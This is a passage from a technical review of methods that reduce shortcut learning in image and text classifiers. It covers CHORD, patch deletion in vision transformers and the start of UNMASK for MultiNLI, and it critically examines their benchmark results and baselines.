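*Let Samples Speak*, an earlier paper by the same team, uses this rule with the target encoder alone and gives the exact condition for such a simplified model. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples whose background matches the class, and let the background signal be $B$ times as strong as the bird's. A bias-conflicting example has $d=4[(2\rho-1)B^2-1]$, so it becomes an outlier only when

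$$(2\rho-1)B^2>1$$

The spurious feature must therefore be strong and its correlation with the class fairly high. Lin and colleagues' theorem requires some form of this assumption, which can be wrong. In MCOLOR, where colour is the stable feature, the rule would probably pick out the 15% of images whose colour conflicts with the class and weaken the model's use of colour.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses distances from class centres to divide the training data, but it fits the final head on validation data with group labels.

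#### Testing the splits

CHORD next tests each encoder's split in the target model's features. For every class, it averages the outliers and the remaining examples separately, then takes the midpoint of the two averages as a neutral centre. In the small example, the waterbirds' averages are (−2, 1) and (2, 1), so their neutral centre is (0, 1). The landbirds' is (0, −1).

It then fits a map that moves all examples towards the neutral centres of their classes:

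$$t_v(z)=s_v\odot(z-c_v)+c_v$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The map can only stretch or shrink each feature around a fixed point, and it must be the same for every class, so it can't easily fit an arbitrary split. In the example, the best map multiplies the background by 0 and leaves the bird unchanged. The waterbird on land moves to (0, 1) and is now closest to the waterbirds.

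Li and colleagues call such an example a reversal. It must be an outlier for both the encoder that produced the split and the target model, and the map must return it to its labelled class. The other encoders can therefore only filter the target model's own outliers. They cannot add a bias-conflicting example that the distance rule misses in the target's features.

#### Training the new head

An example's weight depends on how many encoders produced it as a reversal and how many other reversals they produced. Let $R_k^{(v)}$ be encoder $v$'s reversals in class $k$, $K_v$ the number of classes in which it has any, and $V$ the number of encoders with at least one reversal. Then

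$$w_i=\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v:\,i\in R^{(v)}}\frac{1}{K_v\,|R^{(v)}_{y_i}|}$$

If an encoder produces 20 waterbirds and 80 landbirds, it adds 1/40 to each waterbird's sum and 1/160 to each landbird's, so each class gets a total of 1/2.

Half of each training batch is drawn from the reversals according to these weights. The other half comes from examples whose features in the target model are nearest to the right class. The new head is trained on both halves after the target model's map transforms their features. The finished classifier needs only the target encoder, that map and the new head.

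### Benchmark results

Li and colleagues report the following worst-group accuracies for a ResNet-50 on images and BERT on text. Group DRO and DFR train on group labels, while AFR uses them only to choose settings:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.60% | 47.20% | 68.12% | 57.06% | 61.25% |
| AFR | 90.40% | 82.00% | 73.40% | 68.70% | 78.63% |
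| ShortcutProbe | 90.80% | 83.40% | 74.30% | 79.90% | 82.10% |
| Evidential Alignment | 92.20% | 84.40% | 74.50% | 80.20% | 82.83% |
| CHORD | 93.11% | 89.06% | 75.25% | 80.52% | 84.49% |
| Group DRO | 91.40% | 88.90% | 77.70% | 69.90% | 81.98% |
| DFR | 92.90% | 88.30% | 74.70% | 70.10% | 81.50% |

CHORD's mean is 23 points above that of ordinary training, but only 1.7 points above that of Evidential Alignment, the next best method without group labels. The two methods differ most clearly on CelebA.

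For each competing method, Li and colleagues list the better of its published result and their own reproduction. This helps avoid understating the competitors' performance, but the rows come from different training runs and different ways of choosing settings. For example, the 72.6% and 47.2% for ordinary training match Liu and colleagues' results, which relied on validation group labels. CHORD needs no group labels to choose when to stop, but Li and colleagues don't explain how they chose its other settings.

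CHORD also improved ViT-B/16, using only DINO, MAE and CLIP as extra encoders. WGA rose from 78.97% to 89.42% on Waterbirds and from 39.72% to 87.36% on CelebA. Ghosal and colleagues got almost the same Waterbirds result, 89.3%, from ordinary fine-tuning alone, so better pretraining or longer training might have achieved as much there. Ye and colleagues reached 86.4% and 86.8% on Waterbirds with two differently pretrained vision transformers. The CelebA result is more impressive because ordinary training had done so badly there.

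On CheXpert, a collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays, CHORD raised WGA from 31.21% to 71.43%, while average accuracy fell from 89.78% to 81.62%. Group DRO reached a WGA of 74.50%. Zheng and colleagues report 75.0% for ShortcutProbe, but their ordinary model scored 22.0% rather than 31.21%, so the two experiments probably differ in more than the method.

Two further tests suggest that CHORD isn't limited to one known attribute. On the swapped CelebA task, where the model predicts gender instead of blond hair, CHORD raised WGA from 87.22% to 96.03% with the same settings. Li and colleagues then trained one model to recognise emotions in speech and evaluated it with five groupings by sex, race, age, and sex and race together. CHORD raised WGA for all five, from an average of 59.63% to 67.02%.

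### How much the validation data contributes

CHORD uses the validation split to find outliers, fit the maps and train the new head. In Waterbirds, that split is balanced by background, so the background no longer predicts the class in the new head's training data, even if nobody selects any examples.

In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) retrained the head on half of the validation set, sampling the classes equally but using no group labels. WGA was 92.6% on Waterbirds and 80.4% on CivilComments, both within a percentage point of CHORD's. Li and colleagues don't include this baseline in their table. It averages 77.9% WGA over the four data sets, so it would account for about 70% of CHORD's improvement over ordinary training, although the training details differ.

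Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested why retraining the last layer helps. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for training and held-out data, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining brought clear gains only when the held-out data was more balanced than the training data. In normal training, they found little sign of the collapse they had first suspected as the cause, in which the features of training images converge towards their class averages while those of unseen images don't.

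Zheng and colleagues similarly found that ShortcutProbe was barely better than ordinary training on Waterbirds when it used training images instead of validation images. They attribute this to the model already classifying most training images correctly, which leaves few errors to learn from. The lack of balance in the training images probably contributed too.

The balanced backgrounds also undermine the theory behind CHORD's distance rule, because the left side of the condition is zero when $\rho=0.5$. In the simplified model, the rule then can't find a bias-conflicting example, however strong the background is. It may still find some in practice, because real features can mix bird and background, but the Waterbirds result is weak evidence that CHORD finds the right images.

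CelebA is a better test because its validation set has 2,874 blond women and only 182 blond men, so sampling the classes equally leaves gender strongly correlated with hair colour. LaBonte and colleagues' simple retraining reached 73.7% on CelebA, and CHORD reached 89.06%. On MultiNLI, where the validation set is also skewed, simple retraining reached 64.7% and CHORD 75.25%. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter on these two data sets. Li and colleagues don't report how many blond men were among the reversals, which would show more directly whether CHORD had found the smallest group.

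### Two versions of CivilComments

CHORD appears to beat Group DRO and DFR, which both use group labels, by more than 10 points on CivilComments. This is probably because the scores are based on different definitions of the groups. The data set records whether a comment mentions each of eight identities, such as "female" or "Muslim". Some researchers pair each identity with each of the two classes, which gives 16 overlapping groups. Others merge the identities into a single feature, whether the comment mentions any of them, which gives four groups. Merging can hide poor accuracy on one identity, so WGA is usually higher with four groups.

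Kirichenko and colleagues state that DFR's 70.1% is the lowest accuracy among the 16 groups. Hill and colleagues state that AFR's 68.7% also comes from the version with separate identities. With four groups, LaBonte and colleagues measured 81.8% for their own implementation of DFR. They also list earlier results of 78.8% for DFR and 80.4% for Group DRO.

Li and colleagues say that all the methods in their comparison use the same group definitions, but they don't say how many groups there are. Their 80.52% fits the four-group results much better. Ye and colleagues, whose 80.2% is in the same column, list four groups in their appendix.

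If CHORD did use four groups, its lead over the supervised methods largely disappears. Replacing only the CivilComments figures raises Group DRO's mean from 81.98% to 84.6% and DFR's from 81.50% to between 83.7% and 84.4%, about level with CHORD's 84.49%. Matching them would still be a strong result for a method that doesn't use group labels.

### What the other encoders add

To test whether the extra encoders provide real information, Li and colleagues replaced the outliers found by each of the six pretrained encoders on CelebA with the same number of randomly chosen examples per class. Worst-group accuracy fell from 89.06% to 75.28%.

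This shows that the content of the splits matters, but the 14-point difference overstates the encoders' contribution because six random splits did worse than the target model's features alone, which gave 84.27%. The real encoders added about 5 points to that baseline. The gain was similar when Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with three separately trained target models, where CHORD averaged 88.60% and the target features alone 82.91%.

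A smaller experiment shows that the reversal test limits the damage from one bad split. Adding CLIP's split to the target's gave 85.90% with or without the test. Using a fully random split instead of CLIP's gave 83.42% with the test and 77.10% without it. However, the test couldn't prevent the large drop when all six splits were random.

The weights matter as well. Treating all reversals equally, instead of weighting them, lowered CHORD's WGA on CelebA to 86.78%.

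The extra encoders also bring in human knowledge from their pretraining. CLIP and BLIP, for example, learned from images with captions. But captions don't seem to be essential on CelebA. SimCLR and DINO learned from images without labels or captions, and adding only one of them to the target model gave 87.78% with SimCLR and 87.39% with DINO. Adding only CLIP gave 86.84%, and adding only BLIP gave 87.49%.

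## Skin lesions, knee X-rays and cartons: finding and deleting shortcut patches in a vision transformer

Le and colleagues found that some neurons responded to a skin lesion in one image and to a coloured bandage beside the lesion in another. Retraining the last layer can't correct such a neuron, but if the bandage is removed before the encoder processes the image, the neuron can't respond to it. Vision transformers allow this because they still run when some tokens are missing. Kuhn and colleagues' pipeline, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in October 2025, finds suspicious patches, deletes them and then retrains the last layer, all without group labels.

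The pipeline starts from a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-1k and fine-tuned in the ordinary way. All later steps use a separate validation set with class labels.

### From clusters to suspicious patches

Kuhn and colleagues assume, as GEORGE does, that images with the same spurious feature lie close together in the model's feature space. The detection stage has four steps:

1. Average the final vectors of each image's patches, leaving out the class token. For image $x_i$ with $T=196$ patches, this gives $f(x_i)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} h_L^t(x_i)$, where $h_L^t$ is the vector of patch $t$ after the last layer.
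2. Reduce the 768 numbers in this average to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the images differ most. Then divide the images into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each image to the nearer of two centres.
3. Keep the 20 images nearest to each centre.
4. Score every patch in these images by how much it differs from the patches in the other cluster.

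The score of a patch $p$ is

$$P(p)=\frac{1}{|C_{\text{other}}|}\sum_{q\in C_{\text{other}}}\lVert K(p)-K(q)\rVert_2$$

Here $K(p)$ is the patch's key in the last attention block, averaged over the block's 12 attention heads, and $C_{\text{other}}$ is the set of patches from the other cluster. Plain skin appears in both clusters of a skin-lesion data set, so a skin patch has many close matches in the other cluster and a fairly low score. A blue bandage patch is far from almost every patch in a cluster without bandages, so its score is high. Twenty images contain 3,920 patches, and the method keeps the 200 with the highest scores, an average of ten per image.

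Kuhn and colleagues want these patches to be both distinctive and important for the model's decision. The formula measures only distinctiveness, because it includes neither the class nor the model's answer. Evidence that the model relies on the patches comes later, from the effect of deleting them.

The clusters can be rough. In their supplement, Kuhn and colleagues report a clustering accuracy of 100% for knee X-rays, 91.6% for cartons and 76.0% for skin lesions. They don't define this accuracy, but it is probably the share of images whose cluster matches the presence of the shortcut. About three-quarters of the skin images have no bandage, so putting every image in the "no bandage" cluster would score nearly 76%.

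The later steps seem to compensate for this. Kuhn and colleagues inspected 200 of the selected patches from the skin images, and all contained part of a bandage. The 20 images nearest a cluster's centre can be typical of the shortcut even when many images further out are in the wrong cluster. Using three clusters instead of two lowered WGA from 61.0% to 56.7%, apparently on the skin images.

### Choosing the shortcut cluster

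The next step is to choose which of the two sets of distinctive patches to delete. A person can do this with the help of captions from a vision-language model, but Kuhn and colleagues used an automatic rule in their experiments. They expected a spurious feature to occur mostly in one class, and the model to be confident about images that contain it, even when its predictions are wrong.

The first part of the rule is the homogeneity of a cluster:

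$$h_c=1-\frac{H(C\mid K)}{H(C)}$$

$H(C)$ is the entropy of the class labels, a measure of how mixed they are. It is 1 bit when there are two equally common classes. $H(C\mid K)$ is the entropy that remains once we know the cluster. This is normally an average over all clusters, but the example below compares two clusters, so it uses the entropy within each one.

The skin validation set has 200 images per class. At the same rates as in the training set, 100 benign images and 1 malignant image would have a bandage. If the clusters separated the images perfectly by bandage, their scores would be:

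| Cluster | Benign | Malignant | Entropy within the cluster | $h_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a bandage | 100 | 1 | 0.08 bits | 0.92 |
| Without a bandage | 100 | 199 | 0.92 bits | 0.08 |

The second part uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability $f_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 0 or 1:

$$BS=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

A confident correct answer scores close to 0 and a confident wrong answer close to 1. The rule computes one Brier score for the cluster's dominant class, $b_{dc}$, and another for its other class, $b_{nc}$. It then chooses the cluster with the highest value of

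$$\lambda_1h_c+\lambda_2e^{-b_{dc}}+\lambda_3\left(1-e^{-b_{nc}}\right)$$

with equal weights that add up to 1. Suppose the model gives bandaged benign images a 98% probability of being benign, and the one bandaged malignant image only a 5% probability of being malignant. The Brier scores are 0.0004 and 0.90, and the cluster's total is (0.92 + 1.00 + 0.59)/3 = 0.84. In the other cluster, suppose the model gives the right class a probability of 90% for malignant images and 80% for benign ones. The total there is (0.08 + 0.99 + 0.04)/3 = 0.37, so the rule correctly chooses the bandages.

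The example also shows that the last term can depend on very little data, since $b_{nc}$ comes from a single malignant image in a perfect bandage cluster. In the real clusters, most of the malignant images grouped with the bandages were probably misplaced unbandaged ones, which the model may have classified correctly. Misplaced images also lower homogeneity. If 24% of the images in every group were in the wrong cluster, the bandage cluster would contain 100 benign and about 48 malignant images. Its homogeneity would fall from 0.92 to 0.09, compared with 0.03 for the other cluster. The rule chose correctly in the published experiments, but its margin on the skin images may have been small.

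### Deleting the tokens

The 200 selected patches are examples of what to delete. To find similar patches in a new image, Kuhn and colleagues use a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which gives an item the majority label of the stored examples closest to it. The stored examples are keys from two sources:

- patches to delete, which are the high-scoring patches from the shortcut cluster
- patches to keep, which are an equal number of low-scoring patches from the other cluster

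The second set contains patches that resemble something in the shortcut cluster, such as ordinary skin. It leaves out patches distinctive of the other cluster, which might include parts of malignant lesions. The classifier therefore has no direct examples of some of the most useful patches to keep.

The keys come from the last attention block, so the model has to process the whole image once before the pipeline can choose what to delete. The model then processes the image again without the flagged tokens. The pipeline deletes these tokens after the position embeddings are added and before the first layer, so no layer in the second run receives anything from the deleted patches.

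Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, had already shown why deleting a patch's token is better than painting over the patch. They removed growing numbers of 16-by-16 patches from ImageNet images, blacking them out for a ResNet-50 and dropping their tokens for a small vision transformer. The ResNet's prediction often changed even when the least relevant patches were removed first. With a quarter of the image gone, most of its new predictions had little to do with the original picture. They shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", apparently because of the pattern of black squares. The transformer's prediction mostly stayed the same or changed to a related class.

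Jain and colleagues also retrained both networks on images with half of the patches removed. This helped the ResNet a lot but barely changed the transformer, which suggests that a transformer can cope with missing tokens without special training. The drift towards "carton" matters here because cartons are one of the classes in Kuhn and colleagues' experiments, so blacking out the shortcut there could have created a new bias towards that class.

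The final step is to fit a new last layer to the features of the validation images after deletion. In the first version of the paper, from January 2025, Kuhn and colleagues labelled this variant "+ DFR" and called it analogous to Deep Feature Reweighting. In the later version, they report the same accuracies but state that the step is not analogous to DFR, because it uses no group labels.

Retraining on these images does not ensure that the model relies only on core features, although Kuhn and colleagues argue that it does. The new layer can still use any part of the bandage that the classifier missed, and any other shortcut in the images. The absence of the deleted patches could also become a clue, since about 100 benign validation images have a bandage to delete and only one malignant image does. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that this clue would be weak, but nobody has tested it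 in this pipeline.

### Three data sets with known shortcuts

Kuhn and colleagues tested the pipeline on three tasks with two classes each. They passed over Waterbirds and CelebA because they considered vision transformers already robust on them. The training sets were:

| Data set | Task | Images per class | Spurious feature | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC | Benign or malignant skin lesion | 2,000 | Coloured bandage | 1,000 benign, 10 malignant |
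| Knee X-rays | No osteoarthritis or moderate osteoarthritis | 1,000 | Letter marker, L or R | 50% of healthy knees, 2.5% of arthritic ones |
| ImageNet-W | Carton or a similar-looking storage class | 300 | Chinese characters | Cartons only |

The bandages on benign lesions are real, but the original collection has no malignant lesions with bandages. Kuhn and colleagues therefore cut bandages out of unused training images and pasted them onto images of malignant lesions in an image editor, varying their size, colour and position. They made 10 such images for training and another 100 for testing.

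Kuhn and colleagues inserted every marker in the knee data themselves. They cut an L and an R out of a hand X-ray and wrote a program to paste the correct letter into one of the four corners, rotated by up to 5 degrees. Radiographers do use such markers, but real ones vary more than these copies of the same two letters. The inserted markers' uniformity probably explains why clustering was perfect on this data set.

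ImageNet-W has the most natural shortcut. Earlier research found that many of ImageNet's carton pictures carry Chinese watermarks. The test set contains 200 images without a watermark, 100 from each class, and the same 200 with one added. Since ViT-B/16 was pretrained on ImageNet, it may have learned to associate the watermarks with cartons before Kuhn and colleagues fine-tuned it.

Each data set therefore has one known shortcut that covers a small, well-defined area. This makes it possible to check whether the method found the shortcut, but it is also the easiest case for a method that deletes patches.

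### Accuracy before and after

Kuhn and colleagues ran each experiment three times. The worst-group accuracies, with standard deviations, were:

| Method | ISIC | Knee X-rays | ImageNet-W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.7 ± 3.7% | 37.3 ± 4.8% | 69.0 ± 4.2% |
| SUBG | 52.7 ± 3.7% | 47.7 ± 7.6% | 80.3 ± 3.3% |
| DFR | 59.3 ± 6.8% | 41.7 ± 7.8% | 80.3 ± 4.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 66.3 ± 4.1% | 40.0 ± 2.8% | 72.0 ± 2.9% |
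| Deletion only | 61.0 ± 2.4% | 80.0 ± 8.6% | 75.0 ± 2.4% |
| Deletion and a new last layer | 74.7 ± 7.0% | 81.7 ± 6.3% | 87.0 ± 6.5% |

The full method improved on ordinary training by 23 points on ISIC, 44 on the knee X-rays and 18 on ImageNet-W, all large differences compared with the variation between runs. Its lead over the best competing method is clear only on the knee X-rays, where it is 34 points. The leads of 8 points on ISIC and 7 on ImageNet-W could be due to chance, given three runs and standard deviations of up to 7 points.

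Hill and colleagues found that retraining the last layer helps mainly when the held-out data is more balanced than the training data. The ISIC and knee validation sets are about as skewed as the training sets, so balance can't explain the improvement there. This makes the improvement more convincing than some of the results for last-layer retraining.

Deletion alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement on the knee X-rays, but only about 40% on ISIC and a third on ImageNet-W. Kuhn and colleagues don't report a control that retrains the last layer on the same images without deleting anything, so part of the remaining improvement could come from the extra training rather than from the deleted patches.

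They also counted how many images lost at least one patch:

| Data set | Images with the shortcut | Images without it |
|---|---|---|
| ISIC | 89.6% | 5.0% |
| Knee X-rays | 100% | 0% |
| ImageNet-W | 86.0% | 8.5% |

The classifier therefore leaves most clean images unchanged. But a bandage or a watermark can cover many patches, and an image counts as a success in the first column even if only one of those patches was deleted.

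### How much deletion restored

The published averages make it possible to estimate what happened to the other groups. Kuhn and colleagues report average group accuracy as well as accuracy on the worst group. If the first is the plain average of four groups, then

$$\text{average of the other three}=\frac{4\times\text{average of all four}-\text{worst group}}{3}$$

This gives the following estimates:

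| Data set | Method | "Worst" group | All four groups | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC | Ordinary training | 51.7% | 86.2% | 97.7% |
| | Deletion only | 61.0% | 87.3% | 96.1% |
| | Deletion and a new last layer | 74.7% | 88.7% | 93.4% |
| Knee X-rays | Ordinary training | 37.3% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| | Deletion only | 80.0% | 80.7% | 80.9% |
| | Deletion and a new last layer | 81.7% | 81.0% | 80.8% |
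| ImageNet-W | Ordinary training | 69.0% | 91.2% | 98.6% |
| | Deletion only | 75.0% | 93.1% | 99.1% |
| | Deletion and a new last layer | 87.0% | 95.3% | 98.1% |

On the knee X-rays, the full method's accuracy on the "worst" group is higher than its average over all four groups, which would be impossible if that group were really the worst. This happened because Kuhn and colleagues chose the worst group in advance (arthritic knees with a marker) and kept reporting on it after another group had become worse. By the usual definition, worst-group accuracy was at most 80.8%. The difference is small, but Le and colleagues' results on skin lesions have the same problem.

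More importantly, deleting patches made the model less accurate on the other groups. On the knee X-rays, deletion without retraining lowered their combined accuracy by about 26 points. X-rays without a marker lost no patches, so the model's answers for them could not have changed, and the whole drop must have come from healthy knees with a marker. Even if the model had classified all of these correctly before, it would have classified only 74% correctly afterwards.

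A successful repair should cause part of that drop, because the model had been classifying these knees correctly partly by relying on the marker. But the drop is larger than this explains. After deletion, accuracy on X-rays with a marker was at most 77%, averaged over the two classes, whereas on X-rays without one it was at least 84%. Deleting a marker therefore left the X-ray harder to classify than one that never had a marker.

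ImageNet-W allows a closer comparison because the same test pictures appear with and without a watermark. The ordinarily trained model averaged 98.6% on the other three groups, so it must have classified at least 95.8% of the clean storage images correctly. It scored 69.0% on the watermarked copies. Deletion alone raised this to 75.0%, recovering about 6 of the 27 or more points lost to the watermark. The classifier may have missed many of the watermark's patches, or the deleted patches may have contained useful parts of the object underneath.

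#### Keys from the last block

Choosing patches by their keys in the last attention block may also cause errors. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) studied how the influence of a visual cue spreads through a network. They ran a model on an image and on a copy without the cue. At each layer, they replaced the image's internal states at the cue's location with those from the copy, and measured how far the model's answer moved towards its answer for the copy.

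This replacement undid most of the cue's effect in early layers but did little in later ones, because information about the cue had already reached other locations. For ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds, the median image reached this transition 57% of the way through the network, at about layer 7 of 12.

This supports deleting tokens before the first layer, as Kuhn and colleagues do. But it is a problem for detection, because by the last block the key of an ordinary patch may contain information about a marker elsewhere in the image. The classifier could then delete parts of the knee along with the marker. That would fit the knee X-ray results, where images without a marker lost nothing and images with one became harder to classify than they should have been. Kuhn and colleagues don't report how many deleted patches lay outside the markers, which would test this explanation.

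Wang and Lu found a similar trade-off on Waterbirds. Removing the background from the input raised WGA from 75.8% to 85.7%, but lowered accuracy from 98.1% to 93.0% on images whose background matched the class. These figures are averages over a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. Wang and Lu edited the images rather than deleting tokens, so their results don't test Kuhn and colleagues' method.

Their own method, Evidence Reset, selects an intermediate layer for each image and replaces the states at the cue's location with a small network's estimate of what they would have been without the cue. WGA rose to 93.8%, and accuracy on the matching images was 97.2%. But the method requires the cue's location as input. For Waterbirds, Wang and Lu used the bird outlines included in the dataset. Kuhn and colleagues' pipeline has to find the location itself, which is the harder part when nobody knows what the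 shortcut is.

### Weak baselines and unclear tuning

Kuhn and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms methods that require group labels, but the data sets put those methods at a disadvantage because the smallest groups are tiny. SUBG is left with 40 training images on ISIC and about 100 on the knee X-rays, which is very few for fine-tuning a transformer. Its average accuracy on the knee X-rays was only 57.3%, not far above chance. DFR also needs balanced groups, but the ISIC validation set has only about one malignant image with a bandage. Kuhn and colleagues don't explain how either method balanced the groups on ImageNet-W, where no storage image in the original data had a watermark.

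A follow-up from the same research groups shows how much this matters. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, tested DFR on ISIC with different numbers of labelled images per group. With a ResNet-50, whose WGA was 33.5% after ordinary training, the results were:

| Labelled images per group | DFR | SUBG |
|---|---|---|
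| 25 | 20.6% | 27.7% |
| 50 | 30.3% | 38.4% |
| 100 | 58.4% | 61.6% |
| 200 | 73.0% | 58.1% |

DFR was worse than doing nothing with 25 labelled images per group, but improved WGA by almost 40 points with 200. The results are for a convolutional network, so the 73.0% isn't directly comparable with the 74.7% that token deletion reached. Still, they suggest that Kuhn and colleagues' comparison mostly shows how the methods perform when bias-conflicting examples are scarce. Such examples often are scarce in practice, so the comparison is useful, but it doesn't show that finding shortcuts without labels is better than having plenty of labels.

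#### Possible uses of group information

The paper is also unclear about how Kuhn and colleagues chose their settings. They used Optuna, a program that searches automatically for good values, but they don't state which score it maximised or on which images. This is the same issue that affected Just Train Twice, whose WGA on CelebA halved when Liu and colleagues chose settings without group labels. There are three main possibilities:

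- If Optuna maximised average accuracy on the validation set, the method used no group labels, as the paper claims.
- If it maximised validation WGA, the method used group labels indirectly. On ISIC, that score would depend on about one image.
- If it used test accuracy, the published results are too high.

Such a search could affect several of the pipeline's settings, including the number of neighbours in the classifier and the learning rate for the new last layer. Kuhn and colleagues do give fixed values for the number of clusters, images and patches, and for the weights in the selection rule.

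The retraining and test data may also overlap. According to the supplement, Kuhn and colleagues made the 100 bandaged malignant test images by adding bandages to malignant images "from the validation set". If they retrained the last layer on this same validation set, the new layer had already learned the right class for the same lesions without bandages. This could have raised the full method's 74.7% on ISIC, and perhaps DFR's result too. It wouldn't affect the 61.0% for deletion alone, which involves no retraining.

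An independent replication could settle these questions, but none appears to have been published by December 2026. Wang and Lu cite the method but don't rerun it. Ahsan and colleagues reused the design of the ISIC data, but they tested two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and did not delete any tokens.

### Shortcuts that have no patch

Deletion works only if the spurious feature occupies patches that the model can do without. A bandage beside a lesion is suitable, but one that partly covers the lesion may not be, because deleting a token removes a whole 16-by-16-pixel square, which may include part of the lesion. The camera traces that Stojnić and colleagues studied cover the whole image, so deletion can't work on them.

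It is less clear whether the method can handle large backgrounds. Unlike Kang and colleagues, Kuhn and colleagues delete all similar patches together, so their method could in principle remove a whole forest. They didn't run it on Waterbirds, so this is untested.

Ahsan and colleagues' method doesn't need the spurious feature's location. They train a sparse autoencoder to separate signals that single neurons mix together. This small network re-expresses the encoder's features as a larger set of units, few of which are active at once. They then switch off the 1% of units whose activity correlates most strongly with the labelled presence of the spurious feature, and convert the rest back into ordinary features for the unchanged last layer. With 25 labelled images per group, this raised a ResNet-50's WGA from 33.5% to 74.9% on ISIC and from 67.9% to 83.3% on Waterbirds, where the spurious feature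 is the whole background. Someone still has to know what the spurious feature is and label it in 100 images. Labels from a single class worked nearly as well, giving 74.3% on ISIC and 81.8% on Waterbirds.

Even perfect deletion can't restore core features that the encoder never learned. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy (2025) trained networks, including a vision transformer, on clean and skewed versions of the same data to find which layers caused the loss of accuracy. Layers throughout the networks contributed. Early layers mainly encoded the spurious features, while deeper layers mainly lost core features that would have been useful on clean data.

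Such losses may explain why average accuracy over the four groups of knee X-rays rose to only 81%. Kuhn and colleagues didn't train a model on X-rays without markers, so it isn't clear whether 81% is close to the best possible result for this task or whether training on images with markers did lasting damage to the encoder.

### Core features that look like shortcuts

The automatic rule looks for a cluster that belongs mostly to one class and that the model classifies confidently. A good core feature can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of the malignant lesions in a data set had a distinctive dark texture that appeared in only one benign lesion. A cluster of these lesions would contain 100 malignant images and 1 benign one, and its homogeneity would be 0.92, the same as for the bandages. If the model were equally confident, the total score would also be the same, 0.84. The pipeline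 would then delete the texture and train the last layer to classify images without it.

Adjusting the formula can't solve this in general, because Lin and colleagues proved that inputs and class labels alone don't determine which feature is spurious. The rule instead assumes that the most one-sided cluster is spurious. Kuhn and colleagues' data sets satisfy this assumption by design, but a data set with a clear visual sign of disease might not.

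The rule also cannot identify a data set as free of shortcuts. It compares two clusters and always selects one, and the pipeline then deletes patches that resemble it. A minimum score would help with weak clusters, but not with the dark texture, which scores as highly as a real shortcut.

Kuhn and colleagues describe human feedback on the choice as crucial. They give the example of Chinese characters, which are spurious for recognising a carton but could be a core feature for working out where a photograph was taken. They recommend the automatic rule only for a quick first look at a data set, but they used it in all their experiments. They already knew each shortcut, so they could confirm that the rule had chosen correctly. The accuracies therefore show how well deletion works when the choice is correct.

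Using a reviewer means the method is no longer fully unsupervised, but it adds little work. The reviewer makes one decision about a group of patches, whereas group labels require a decision about every image, and Kang and colleagues' method needs a box around every object. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, 2025) similarly uses a partly automated process to label suspected biases. It found and reduced shortcuts on four medical data sets, in both vision transformers and convolutional networks.

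The reviewer still needs to understand the task. Almost anyone can tell that a letter in the corner of an X-ray is not a sign of arthritis, but it takes a dermatologist to judge whether a dark texture on a mole is an artefact or a symptom.

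## UNMASK: finding and testing shortcuts in text classifiers

In text, a researcher can often write a suspected shortcut as an exact rule, such as "the second sentence contains the word 'never'". A computer can then apply the rule to every example, so nobody has to label them one by one. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses language models to write such rules and to help test whether a classifier relies on them. The rules that pass this test define the groups for retraining.

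### Word overlap and negation in language inference

Their main test case is MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral toward the second (the hypothesis). In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trace the shortcuts in such data to the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. Each worker received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each class. A worker can easily contradict a premise by adding a negation word, or write something that follows from it by dropping some of its words.

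Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 53.9% of the MultiNLI test pairs right, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common class. Entailment depends on both sentences, so the extra accuracy must come from the workers' habits.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and fails to in only 261. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, so a model could learn a second shortcut based on negation for these pairs and still predict entailment from word overlap in others.

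HANS, a test set built from sentence templates, exposes the overlap shortcut. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor", although it contains every word of that sentence. HANS has 30,000 pairs with full overlap, and half of them are entailments, so a model that relies only on overlap scores 50%. BERT was nearly perfect on the entailments but far below chance on the rest. It got 0% on pairs that only swap the subject and the object. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of the pairs.

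The training data seems to be the main cause. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to the training set, BERT did very well on HANS.

HANS probably exaggerates the problem, though. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, tested RoBERTa-large, a text transformer similar to BERT, on pairs with high overlap but no entailment. The model got 56.2% right on HANS and 93.6% on such pairs from MultiNLI. HANS also requires grammar that is rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive voice, which may partly explain a low score.

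### Earlier label-free methods for BERT

Two methods from 2020 reduced these shortcuts in BERT without anyone having to say what the shortcuts were. Like Just Train Twice, they rely on the errors of a first model.

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, trained a copy of BERT on a small random sample for several epochs, so that it learned mostly surface patterns. They then gave less weight to the training examples that this copy classified correctly and confidently. Accuracy on HANS rose from 61.5% to 69.7%.

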